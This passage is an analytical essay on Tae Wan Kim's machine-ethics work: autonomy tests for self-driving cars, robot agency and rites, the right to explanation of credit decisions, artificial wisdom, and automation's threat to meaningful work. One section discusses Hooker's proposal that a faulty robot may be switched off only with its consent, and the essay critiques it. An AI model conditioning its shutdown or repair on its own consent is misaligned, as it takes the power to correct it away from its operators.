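The sign ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and □ₐ means "rationality requires a to believe that". The other symbols have the same meaning as in the generalization principle. So the plans are consistent if a can rationally believe that both actions could happen, or can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could never apply together. The second condition is enough because two plans can't conflict if their reasons never apply together.

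A pedestrian wants to catch a bus from a stop across the street and plans to cross if no cars are coming. She steps off the kerb without noticing a car, and a bystander, who plans to stop her if she is about to cross and a car is coming, drags her back. She can't both cross and be held back, so the first half of the formula is false. But her reasons include "no cars are coming" and his include "a car is coming", which can't both be true, so the second half is true and he has not violated her autonomy. If he had dragged her back from an empty street, both sets of reasons could have applied and he would have violated her autonomy.

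This accounts for the fact that the bystander helps her do what she had decided to do, which a simple ban on coercion would miss. It also makes the verdict depend on her plan, which he has to guess. If she had decided to cross whatever the traffic, perhaps to reach a child, her reasons would not depend on the road being clear, and the same rescue could be a violation. The words "rationally believe" give the bystander some protection here, since most people who cross a road do not want to be hit by a car.

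In the second case, a pedestrian runs in front of a fast-moving car while another car follows close behind. Braking hard might cause a collision with the car behind, but not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Kim and his co-authors argue that braking is consistent with the other driver's plans because the driver can rationally believe it might cause no collision, however unlikely that is. He can't rationally believe that carrying on is consistent with the pedestrian's plans, and his reasons and the pedestrian's can apply at the same time. Carrying on therefore violates autonomy, so the driver must brake, and with only one option left there is no need to check the other principles. Kim and his co-authors add that surveying drivers would be pointless because physics determines whether the test propositions are true.

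### Wishes, plans and consent

Hooker and Kim's principle gives a different answer from the Andersons' in the medication case. Hooker and Kim deny that notifying the supervisor violates the patient's autonomy. She would prefer the supervisor not to know, but a preference is not an action plan, and the notification does not stop her from doing anything. They then change the case so that patients who miss their medicine lose certain privileges. Notifying the supervisor now blocks the patient's plan to use those privileges, so the machine may do it only if she agreed to this policy when she entered the institution, understood the consequences, and had realistic alternatives.

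Consent works by changing a person's plan. Once a surgical patient knows the risks, his plan to travel next month becomes a plan to travel if there are no complications. If complications keep him at home, the surgeon hasn't interfered with that plan.

Because the principle protects plans but not wishes, it doesn't entitle everyone to whatever they want, but it also leaves privacy poorly protected. Someone who secretly reads a patient's diary might not obstruct anything she plans to do. The principle protects her secrets only if she has decided to take steps to keep them, not if she merely hopes to, which seems a poor way to settle what others may do with them.

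Consent is a further problem because people can plan or agree to their own mistreatment, even to being sold into slavery, as McDonald (2022) points out in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*. In one of his examples, the buyer of a self-driving car accepts terms that let the car keep him locked in unless he is about to do whatever benefits the most people. In another, everyone agrees that cars may swerve into pedestrians to save a larger number of occupants. McDonald argues that all three principles permit both arrangements, although both treat people merely as means.

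Hooker and Kim's conditions on consent answer part of this. Children have not agreed to the swerving policy, and in a society where everyone has to accept it, a pedestrian has no realistic alternative. The case of the buyer of the locking car is harder, since he could have bought another car. McDonald would add Kant's rule against treating anyone merely as a means, but he doubts a machine could recognise when somebody is doing so.

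### Likely harm

The braking case also shows that the principle has little to do with risk. Suppose braking has a 95% chance of killing five people in the car behind, while carrying on will certainly kill the pedestrian. The expected number of deaths is 4.75 if the driver brakes and 1 if he doesn't. The autonomy test still permits braking, because a harmless stop is possible, and forbids carrying on. The utility principle would count the likely deaths, but it is never used to compare the two options.

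Now suppose the pedestrian has a 1% chance of jumping clear. The driver can rationally believe that carrying on might leave the pedestrian unhurt, so the autonomy test no longer protects him. Both options pass the test, and the driver must choose between them by the utility principle. Carrying on has 0.99 expected deaths and braking has 4.75, so the driver should carry on.

Kim could treat very unlikely escapes as no escape at all, but he would have to choose a threshold, and the formula doesn't provide one. He could also count likely harm in the autonomy test itself, but that would bring back the weighing that the test was meant to replace.

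Hooker and Kim do deal with uncertainty about who will be harmed. Someone who throws a bomb into a crowd may not know that it will injure any particular person. They therefore add a principle of joint autonomy, which forbids a plan that must interfere with the plans of a group taken together, provided that those plans could all be carried out together. In the 2018 notation, with n other agents, a plan with reasons C and action A violates their joint autonomy when

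□P(C ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) ∧ □(A ↪ ¬(A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ)).

The arrow ↪ means "interferes with", so the formula requires the agent to believe both that all the reasons could apply together and that her action would stop the others from all carrying out their plans. This covers the bomber, who knows that somebody will be hurt, but not a drunk driver who will probably hurt somebody and might still get home without incident. The driver's action could be condemned only under the other two principles.

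### Whether the definition is circular

The autonomy principle protects only ethical plans, because otherwise it would forbid stopping a mugger. Kim and his co-authors define an unethical plan as one that fails the generalization or utility test, or that interferes with a plan that passes them, "and so on recursively". A recursive definition is sound if applying it always leads eventually to a case that can be settled without applying it again. The generalization test provides such cases because it doesn't refer to the utility or autonomy principle. For example, if a theft fails that test, one may stop the thief without checking anything else.

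The utility test does not provide them, because it compares a plan only with alternatives that respect autonomy. To know whether Ann's plan respects Ben's autonomy, we must know whether Ben's plan is ethical, which depends on how it compares with his alternatives that respect autonomy. If one of Ben's alternatives conflicts with Ann's plan, it counts as respecting autonomy only if Ann's plan is unethical. But whether Ann's plan is ethical was the original question, so here the definition is circular.

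Even without the utility test, some conflicts have no answer. McDonald describes two guests at a party who both want the last slice of brie. Suppose each plan passes the generalization test but conflicts with the other. By the definition, exactly one of the plans is ethical, but nothing determines which. McDonald thinks whoever reaches the table first may take the slice, and he concludes that the principle is too strict. Kim could reply that each guest really plans to take the slice if he gets there first. They can't both get there first, so the conflict disappears. That reply is plausible in this case, but the verdict depends on how someone describes the plan, as it does with the ambulance driver's siren.

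Kim and his co-authors could avoid much of the trouble by returning to the view, held in 2018 but later dropped, that interference runs in only one direction. On that view, pulling someone off the street interferes with her crossing, but her crossing doesn't interfere with the pulling. The later formula treats both plans alike. If generalization alone settled the first cases and interference ran one way, a mugger would interfere with a pedestrian's plan to walk home, while the pedestrian would interfere with nobody. The mugger's plan would therefore be unethical, and anyone could stop him. But Hooker and Kim never analysed interference, so someone would have to judge who is interfering with whom.

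Dropping the utility test from the definition would have another advantage. McDonald objects that maximising utility is very demanding, and including the test in the definition makes this worse. A man who spends Saturday gardening could probably do more good by volunteering. His plan then fails the utility test and counts as unethical, so a neighbour who hides his tools does not violate his autonomy. Hardly anyone spends a day in the most useful way possible, so the principle as written protects very little of what people do.

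### When a machine acts

So far the agent has been a person, even where a machine carries out the plan. In AI, "autonomous" usually describes a machine that pursues its goals without human control. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) call this "independence" and argue that autonomy also requires a rational basis for one's actions.

Hooker and Kim rely on the theory of action from their 2018 paper, a "dual standpoint" theory that they trace to Kant. When a person holds her breath to stop hiccups, one can explain her behaviour by its physical causes or by her reasons, namely that hiccups are annoying and she has heard that holding one's breath helps. Only behaviour that has both kinds of explanation is action, so a mosquito's bite is not an action, because the mosquito has no reasons for it. A person may therefore have acted even when physical causes fully explain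 what happened. Hooker and Kim mention brain scans that can detect a decision to move a finger seconds beforehand, and on their theory moving the finger can still be an action.

The theory does not require the agent to be human. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker 2018), an earlier, single-author version of the article, describes a household robot that has not washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic has advised it to avoid water until he can apply a protective coating. If the owner can routinely have such conversations with the robot and reasonably explain its behaviour by the reasons it gives, she can regard it as an agent. It doesn't matter that she could also predict its behaviour from its program, or that it has no feelings.

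Holding such a conversation is no longer much of a test, since today's language models can give a plausible reason for almost anything they do. The test should be whether a system acts on the reasons it gives. Hooker and Kim recognised part of this problem in 2019, when they wrote that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour and not a reason for it.

### Whether autonomy guarantees ethics

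Hooker and Kim use the theory of action to argue for their main claim, that an autonomous action can't be unethical. On their account, behaviour is autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it, and reasons can explain it only if they are coherent. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent. For example, someone who lies because it is convenient adopts that policy for everyone, but if everyone followed it, nobody would believe the lies. Hooker and Kim conclude that the liar's reasons contradict themselves and cannot explain the lie, so the lie is mere behaviour rather than autonomous action.

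Yet courts and historians regularly explain lies and thefts by people's reasons. "He wanted a watch and thought nobody would catch him" explains a theft well. Hooker and Kim say that reasons need only be coherent enough to explain the behaviour, not good or convincing, and a thief's reasons meet that standard even if they would fail when made universal. The argument therefore fails if "explain" has its ordinary meaning. If instead only reasons that pass the ethical tests can explain anything, then "autonomous" already includes "ethical" and the title is true by definition.

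A robot that attacks people would not be truly autonomous in Hooker and Kim's sense, but defining autonomy this way does not make the robot less dangerous. Hooker writes that an autonomous machine will not reprogram itself to escape ethics, because doing so would be unethical. That is true of a machine that already behaves ethically in every respect, but engineers would still need to find out whether they had built one.

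Hooker and Kim anticipate the complaint that they offer no engineering solution, and reply that the first step is a better concept of autonomy. They do not claim that anyone can or should build truly autonomous machines. This is a fair defence of a philosophical article, but in making it they give up the suggestion that such machines will protect us. The article still offers a demanding specification. The machine would have to state a general reason for each action and work out what would happen if everyone acted on that reason. An ambulance, for example, would have to consider whether drivers would still respond to sirens if every ambulance abused them. Engineers could aim for that, but they would still need a way to check whether they had achieved it.

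### What people and machines would owe each other

Hooker and Kim derive their principles from agency alone, so the principles would bind machines and people equally. An autonomous machine would have the same duties as a person not to deceive people or break agreements with them. It could lie to the Nazi police about where Anne Frank was hiding, because the lie would still keep her location from them even if everyone in that position told it. It could grab its owner's arm to stop her from stealing a phone, but it could not lock her in a closet to stop her from falsifying a tax form, because locking her up would also prevent her from doing many ethical things.

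Hooker and Kim say that respect for autonomy would keep machines from oppressing people in unethical ways. The gardener example shows that this protection is limited. If a plan that fails the utility test is unethical, a robot that calculates utility better than its owner could repeatedly block her wasteful plans without violating her autonomy.

Hooker's earlier version covers in more detail what people would owe machines. Someone who chooses to treat a robot as an agent must not lie to it merely for convenience, lock it away while it behaves well, or throw it out when a better model appears. Hooker doubts that machines are similar enough to sentient beings for people to have a duty to promote their welfare, but he sets that question aside because it does not obviously depend on whether machines are agents. He realises that people could be left with a growing population of obsolete robots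 they must not discard. He considers building mortality into them, but expects that machines clever enough to be autonomous could also repair themselves.

The duty not to interfere could be dangerous if a machine malfunctions. Hooker allows an owner to switch off a faulty robot for repair if it consents, and argues that a fully autonomous robot would consent because it needs the repair to carry out its duties. But an operator who suspects a serious fault can't safely wait for permission. If refusing shows that the robot is not fully autonomous, the operator may switch it off whatever it answers, so asking for its consent makes no difference.

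Hooker and Kim's 2018 conference paper avoids these questions by treating the programmer as the agent. It considers the machine autonomous only in the limited sense that it runs on internal rules without constant human control. The 2019 article keeps this approach for present-day machines and attributes obligations only to truly autonomous ones. The difference matters to designers because, as long as the programmer is the agent, a harmful rule is one that a person should not have written, and nobody has to decide whether the machine has reasons.

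### Roles instead of rights

In 2023 Kim and the business ethicist Alan Strudler proposed another view of how people should treat robots. In a statement from Carnegie Mellon University, Kim says that robots could have moral status without rights, and suggests treating them as bearers of rites. In Confucian ethics, rites include everyday practices, such as greeting someone or giving a gift, through which people recognise one another's roles. Kim and Strudler compare people and robots working together to a basketball team. A guard who fails to pass to an unmarked teammate lets the team down but doesn't violate the teammate's rights.

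On this view, an engineer may kick a robot to test its balance, because the test serves a purpose the two share. The engineer should not kick it for fun, because that would damage the engineer's character. Kim and Strudler worry that giving robots rights would make robots and people rivals. They want the law to assign robots role obligations but no rights.

This fits existing machines better than Hooker's household robot does, since nobody has to settle whether a robot is an agent before deciding how to treat it. But rights are most useful when cooperation breaks down, and Kim and Strudler concede that their model suits families and teams better than relations between strangers. They also allow a robot to have authority over people, such as a warehouse robot that directs workers. The robot must be competent and committed to creating value for everyone involved, and workers must be able to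 object. Workers who never chose the warehouse's goals may still not see themselves as the robot's teammates.

The proposal also has to meet Kim's own objection to deriving values from facts. A role may exist in a warehouse or a family without anyone having a duty to perform it, just as a preference may be common without being right. Kim and Strudler add a moral premise by requiring that a team's purpose include a flourishing life for its members, human and robot. They leave open what flourishing would mean for a robot, and say that for now any answer has to depend on human purposes.

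## Explanation, wisdom and work

On Kim's account of autonomy, consent can make an interference permissible if the person understands what may follow. That condition is hard to meet when a company trains software on people's data, because the company may not know what the software will do with the data. Kim and Bryan Routledge, a finance professor at the Tepper School, therefore propose that companies should have to explain their algorithms' decisions afterwards. *Business Ethics Quarterly* published their article, *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, online in 2021.

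### Consent to what nobody can foresee

Kim and Routledge describe consent as a four-part relation in which person A consents to company B's doing φ to A under explanation ψ. Here φ is the processing of A's data and ψ is what the company says about it beforehand. A credit card applicant can learn in advance that software will assess her, but not which inferences it will draw once it has adapted to new data, or what other uses the company will find for her details. Medicine has a similar problem when researchers want to study tissue that surgeons removed earlier. Nobody could describe that research to the patient before the operation, so Kim and Routledge think she should be able to veto it later.

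They state their argument in two premises, which expand into five steps.

1. If a company cannot foresee how it will use someone's data, no explanation beforehand can fully inform her consent.
2. Her consent can still be good enough if she can reasonably trust the company in matters it could not explain.
3. Such trust is reasonable only if there is evidence that the company will answer for what it does.
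4. Readiness to explain its decisions afterwards provides that evidence in a way nothing else does.
5. So a company that relies on consent owes people explanations afterwards.

This trust requires only that the company follow the rules and answer for breaking them. It doesn't require affection or goodwill, which few people expect from a bank. Kim and Routledge compare asking for consent to making a promise, because both invite trust that it would then be wrong to betray.

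Kim and Routledge classify explanations by timing and content, following Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi. Before a decision, a company can only explain in general how its system works. Afterwards, it can explain why a particular person got a particular result, or give another general explanation, which may differ from the first because the system has changed.

Kim and Routledge add two moral grounds for demanding an explanation after the fact. People the company has harmed or wronged have a right to a remedial explanation, which identifies who must put things right and forms part of any genuine apology. Everyone whose data the company uses also has a right to an updating explanation, because trust should change with the evidence. The remedial right would be of little use without the updating one, since people often need information to find out that someone has wronged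 them. The updating right even covers people who click on pictures of traffic lights to prove they are human. Their clicks may help train image recognition for military drones, which some of them would object to.

### A refused loan

Kim and Routledge illustrate the general and specific explanations with a simple credit model. It multiplies each of an applicant's characteristics x by a weight β and adds up the results:

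y = β₀x₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_K x_K.

In the invented example below, each characteristic is measured in standard deviations from the average, so 0 is average and −2.5 is very low. The bank lends if the score is at least 0.

| | Weight | Applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| Length of credit history | 0.4 | −2.5 | −1.00 |
| Score | | | −0.39 |

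A general explanation would give the largest weights, so the bank would tell the applicant that income and missed payments matter most. That is true but doesn't help her, because she does better than average on both. A specific explanation would give the largest contributions, and she would learn that her application failed because of her short credit history. If her history had been only 1.5 standard deviations below average, she would have scored 0.01 and got the loan.

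Real models may have thousands of weights. Kim and Routledge suggest reporting the five or ten most important factors, so that people can understand the explanation and the company can keep the rest of its model secret. They warn that a short list can hide discrimination. In 2019 Apple's credit card offered David Hansson a limit twenty times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Apple's customer service blamed the algorithm, and its partner Goldman Sachs said it didn't base decisions on gender. A model can disadvantage women without using gender, for example by penalising short credit histories in a population where household accounts are mostly in husbands' names. The bank could then truthfully tell a woman that her history was too short but leave out the more important fact that this criterion disadvantages women.

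The method also requires the model to be a weighted sum. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on all the others, so there is no fixed weight to report. The bank could still rerun the network with a longer credit history and see whether the answer changes. The applicant would then learn what she needs to change, but not why the network treats credit history as it does. Kim and Routledge admit that researchers have not agreed on what makes an explanation good, and argue that a company may reasonably choose a less accurate model that it can explain.

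They say a wronged person should get the kind of explanation a wrongdoer gives a victim, which need not be the kind a computer scientist would want. Even a perfect list of contributions falls short of this, because it gives the causes of the refusal and so is much closer to the scientist's kind. Hooker and Kim had already insisted that a network's output is a cause and not a reason. By that standard, somebody at the bank would have to say why it chose a model that penalises short histories and whether it stands by the choice.

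### The right in European law

When Kim and Routledge wrote, lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gave people any right to an explanation after a decision. Wachter and her co-authors thought it didn't, while Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought it did. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the ruling left open how much a company has to explain.

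The court answered that question on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated his credit too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires Dun & Bradstreet to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. The court suggested telling him how far different data would have changed the result, as in the loan example. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation.

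The court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The ruling is stricter than Kim and Routledge's proposal, which lets the company choose what to summarise.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone and rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

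The 2025 ruling gives people much of what Kim and Routledge wanted, but for a different reason. The court wanted the customer to be able to understand and challenge the decision, whereas Kim and Routledge base the right to an explanation on consent. They concede that the right "loses much of its normative ground" where a company may act without consent, but the court's reason still applies in such cases.

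### Whether anything else could justify trust

The weakest step in Kim and Routledge's argument is the claim that readiness to explain provides evidence of trustworthiness that nothing else does. They call this evidence unique when they state the premise, but later describe it as "perhaps not exhaustive". They also say that approval by the US Food and Drug Administration helps patients trust a medicine. If a regulator can do that for drugs, one could do the same for credit models, and applicants might not need individual explanations.

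Two philosophical critiques support this objection. *No right to an explanation* argues that the most plausible versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can yield the explanations people have moral reasons to want, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. For the Apple card, comparing the limits offered to men and women with similar finances would be a better test for bias than individual explanations. Kim and Routledge themselves cite research on how misleading explanations can manipulate users' trust.

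But an applicant can't learn from an audit of outcomes that the bank confused her with somebody else. She needs to see how the bank treated her own data. So explanation is one good ground for trust among several. That is enough to support a right to explanation in many cases, but not Kim and Routledge's claim that explanation is a unique ground for trust.

Kim could try to reach the same conclusion with his generalization principle. A company that invites trust and then refuses to account for itself resembles someone who makes a false promise, and if every company did so, people should stop trusting companies and stop consenting. Yet Kim and Routledge say that most companies explain little or nothing about how they use data, and people keep clicking "accept". If a click counts as consent, these observations show that the company's plan would still work if every company adopted it. The plan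 fails the generalization principle only if consent means informed and reasonable trust, so Kim needs the argument about trust before he can apply the principle.

### Socrates and artificial wisdom

Explaining a decision does not make it wise. In their 2019 article *From Artificial Intelligence to Artificial Wisdom*, published in the magazine *Computer*, Kim and the business ethicist Santiago Mejia drew on Socrates to describe what wisdom in a machine would be.

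Plato's *Apology* tells how Socrates tried to find someone wiser than himself by questioning politicians, poets and craftsmen. The craftsmen knew their crafts, but they assumed this made them authorities on the most important matters as well. Socrates concluded that he was wiser only in not thinking he knew what he did not know. He kept questioning people about courage, justice and piety, and usually showed that their beliefs contradicted one another.

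A highly intelligent machine could still make the craftsmen's mistake. To be wise in Socrates' sense, it would have to recognise where its competence ends, examine its goals as well as the means to them, and revise its views when questioning exposes a contradiction. Engineers can test the first of these where questions have known answers. If a system assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right. Questions about how to live have no known answers to check against, so the same test can't show whether a system recognises the limits of its moral knowledge. Socratic wisdom therefore gives designers more of an aim than a method.

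It also fits awkwardly with Kim's work on alignment. A rule base needs principles that somebody has already settled, whereas Socrates kept reopening the question of what justice is. His method can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but not which belief to give up, and a consistent set may still be wrong. In both approaches, consistency matters and common opinion doesn't settle what is right.

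The later *Computational ethics* (2022), which ExpertFile lists among Kim's articles, gives people's moral judgments a larger role. Its abstract proposes a computational version of reflective equilibrium, in which principles and considered judgments are adjusted to fit each other. This somewhat resembles Socrates' procedure, but it is harder to reconcile with the hybrid papers, in which learned judgments play no part in justifying a principle.

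Another option is to leave the wisdom to people. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI can improve people morally only if it strengthens their ability to decide for themselves instead of steering their behaviour. A machine that asks good questions need not be wise itself, which makes this an easier goal for engineers. This approach doesn't help with driverless cars, which have to act before there is time for a conversation.

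### What a basic income would not replace

Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, an operations researcher at Tepper, have also written about what people may lose when machines do their jobs well. In a 2019 article, reprinted in *Business and the Ethical Implications of Technology* (Martin, Shilton and Smith, 2022), they imagine the United States in the 2040s. Automation has cut the share of working-age people in paid jobs from about 60% to 35%. Companies are more profitable, and the government uses the extra tax revenue to pay everyone a basic income. Kim and Scheller-Wolf take no position on whether a basic income is good policy, but they argue that even with one, many people with no prospect of a job would struggle to live meaningful lives.

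They rely on the philosopher Susan Wolf's view that meaning arises when someone is engaged in something worth doing, with both parts necessary. A person plugged into a machine that supplies pleasant experiences may be fully engaged but does nothing worthwhile. If Sisyphus, condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever, were generating green electricity without knowing it, his labour would be useful but he would find no fulfilment in it.

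A job can supply both parts. A junior employee at a drug company helps make medicines she could never make alone. She also makes and keeps commitments, judges whether her managers have good reasons for their orders, and develops skills over years. A basic income replaces her wages but does not give her these opportunities.

Kim and Scheller-Wolf say that they are not predicting how many jobs will disappear, but they base the 35% on forecasts from 2013 to 2016. In the best known of these, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at risk. Kim and Scheller-Wolf treat such figures as net job losses, with new jobs already counted. But Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could do, and they say in a passage Kim and Scheller-Wolf quote that they did not account for future wages or the price of capital. The scenario is best read as a supposition about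 what would happen if work became scarce.

### Meaning outside paid work

The philosopher Richard Arneson pointed out in 1990 that people can gain self-esteem from friendship, family life, hobbies and causes they believe in. Kim and Scheller-Wolf agree that a life without paid work can be meaningful, but reply that people would still lose a whole class of opportunities. They also cite studies in which unemployment affects the rest of people's lives. Arneson later wrote, in 2009, that a good life plausibly includes meaningful work.

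Those studies describe people who lost their jobs in societies where most others had one. Daily Philosophy's *Should We Fear Technological Unemployment?* objects that technological unemployment would be different if nobody lost income or recognition, and that people rich enough never to have worked don't seem to find life less meaningful. But in Kim and Scheller-Wolf's scenario, a third of working-age people still have jobs, so the others might well feel excluded, even though not working would be normal. A 60% employment rate already leaves two adults in five without a job, and many of them are students, carers or pensioners whose lives are far from empty.

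Kim has a personal reason to take the problem seriously. He told Falk (2020), in *Meaning of Life and Purpose of Business Analyzed in Study*, that his father went through a crisis of meaning after retiring, even though he had enough money. Such cases show that money is not enough for some people who have built their lives around work. They are weaker evidence about a generation that grew up without expecting to have a job.

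### What companies would owe

Kim and Scheller-Wolf want managers to consider how much work to automate, and what kinds, before automation does damage. Governments may be able to repair some of the damage, but that doesn't entitle companies to cause it. Kim and Scheller-Wolf also apply the is-ought argument to business. Companies can automate a job, and they usually maximise profit, but neither fact shows that they should.

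They find the two main theories of corporate purpose inadequate. Maximising returns to shareholders may make society richer, but their scenario already assumes that everyone has enough money. Under stakeholder theory, managers should balance the interests of everyone the company affects. The theory's usual account of fairness allows those who contribute more to claim more. Displaced workers contribute less and less, so their claims would shrink as their need grew. Delaying automation out of charity wouldn't last, because companies that did it would lose out to competitors.

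Kim and Scheller-Wolf therefore propose a new kind of stakeholder called the agora, after the meeting place of ancient Greek cities. As Falk describes it, a company would cultivate a community of people who deliberate about how it can contribute to the common good, and would gain loyal "fans" in return. Members would compete for places, and the company might reward them with branded goods, or with small shareholdings for the most productive.

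This proposal weakens the case that jobs are especially important. If people can find meaning by deliberating about a soft-drink company's contribution to society, then organised contribution matters more than employment, and a town council or a volunteer ambulance service could provide it. Members would also have little power if managers could ignore their advice. The proposal is more attractive as a modest addition to other forms of public life than as a company's main answer to mass unemployment.

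The argument also rests on a different moral foundation from the alignment papers, which derive duties from consistency in an agent's own reasons. Here an activity is worthwhile if it fits principles that no one could reasonably reject, which is closer to Gabriel's search for principles that others could accept. Kim's generalization test would probably permit the automation that worries him. A company that replaces workers because machines are cheaper could still save money if every company did the same, provided that a basic income kept customers buying. Kim would have to base his objection on the utility principle, counting meaning as part of utility.

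### Advice to companies

Kim has given shorter versions of some of these views as a panellist on responsible AI, the effort to develop and use AI ethically. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Tae Wan Kim* collects four of his answers. He strongly disagreed that responsible AI constrains innovation, citing explainable AI as an example. American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for their decisions, and he argued that such requirements have pushed researchers to develop models that are transparent from the start. His example supports the claim that regulation can direct innovation, though it doesn't show that the constraint has no drawbacks.

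He also disagreed that companies should tie responsible AI to corporate social responsibility, which he considers largely strategic. He noted that Enron gave to charity while deceiving people. Customers can see charitable work but rarely see the technical work of making a system fair, so a company that pursues ethics for its reputation has little incentive to do that technical work. The same worry applies to the agora, since a company would have a commercial reason to favour members who flatter the brand.

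Kim strongly agreed that mature responsible-AI programmes reduce system failures, arguing that an unethical system is by definition not successful. This argument has the same weakness as the claim that truly autonomous machines are ethical, because it makes the conclusion true by definition and leaves open whether such programmes prevent any harm.

Kim's most cautious answer, which ExpertFile dates to April 2022, was about whether responsible AI belongs on top management's agenda. He neither agreed nor disagreed, and asked for more evidence. He cited Google's firing of Timnit Gebru, a researcher on its AI ethics team, over a paper on the ethical problems of large language models. He said top management's involvement had done harm in that case, and stressed that an internal ethics team needs independence.
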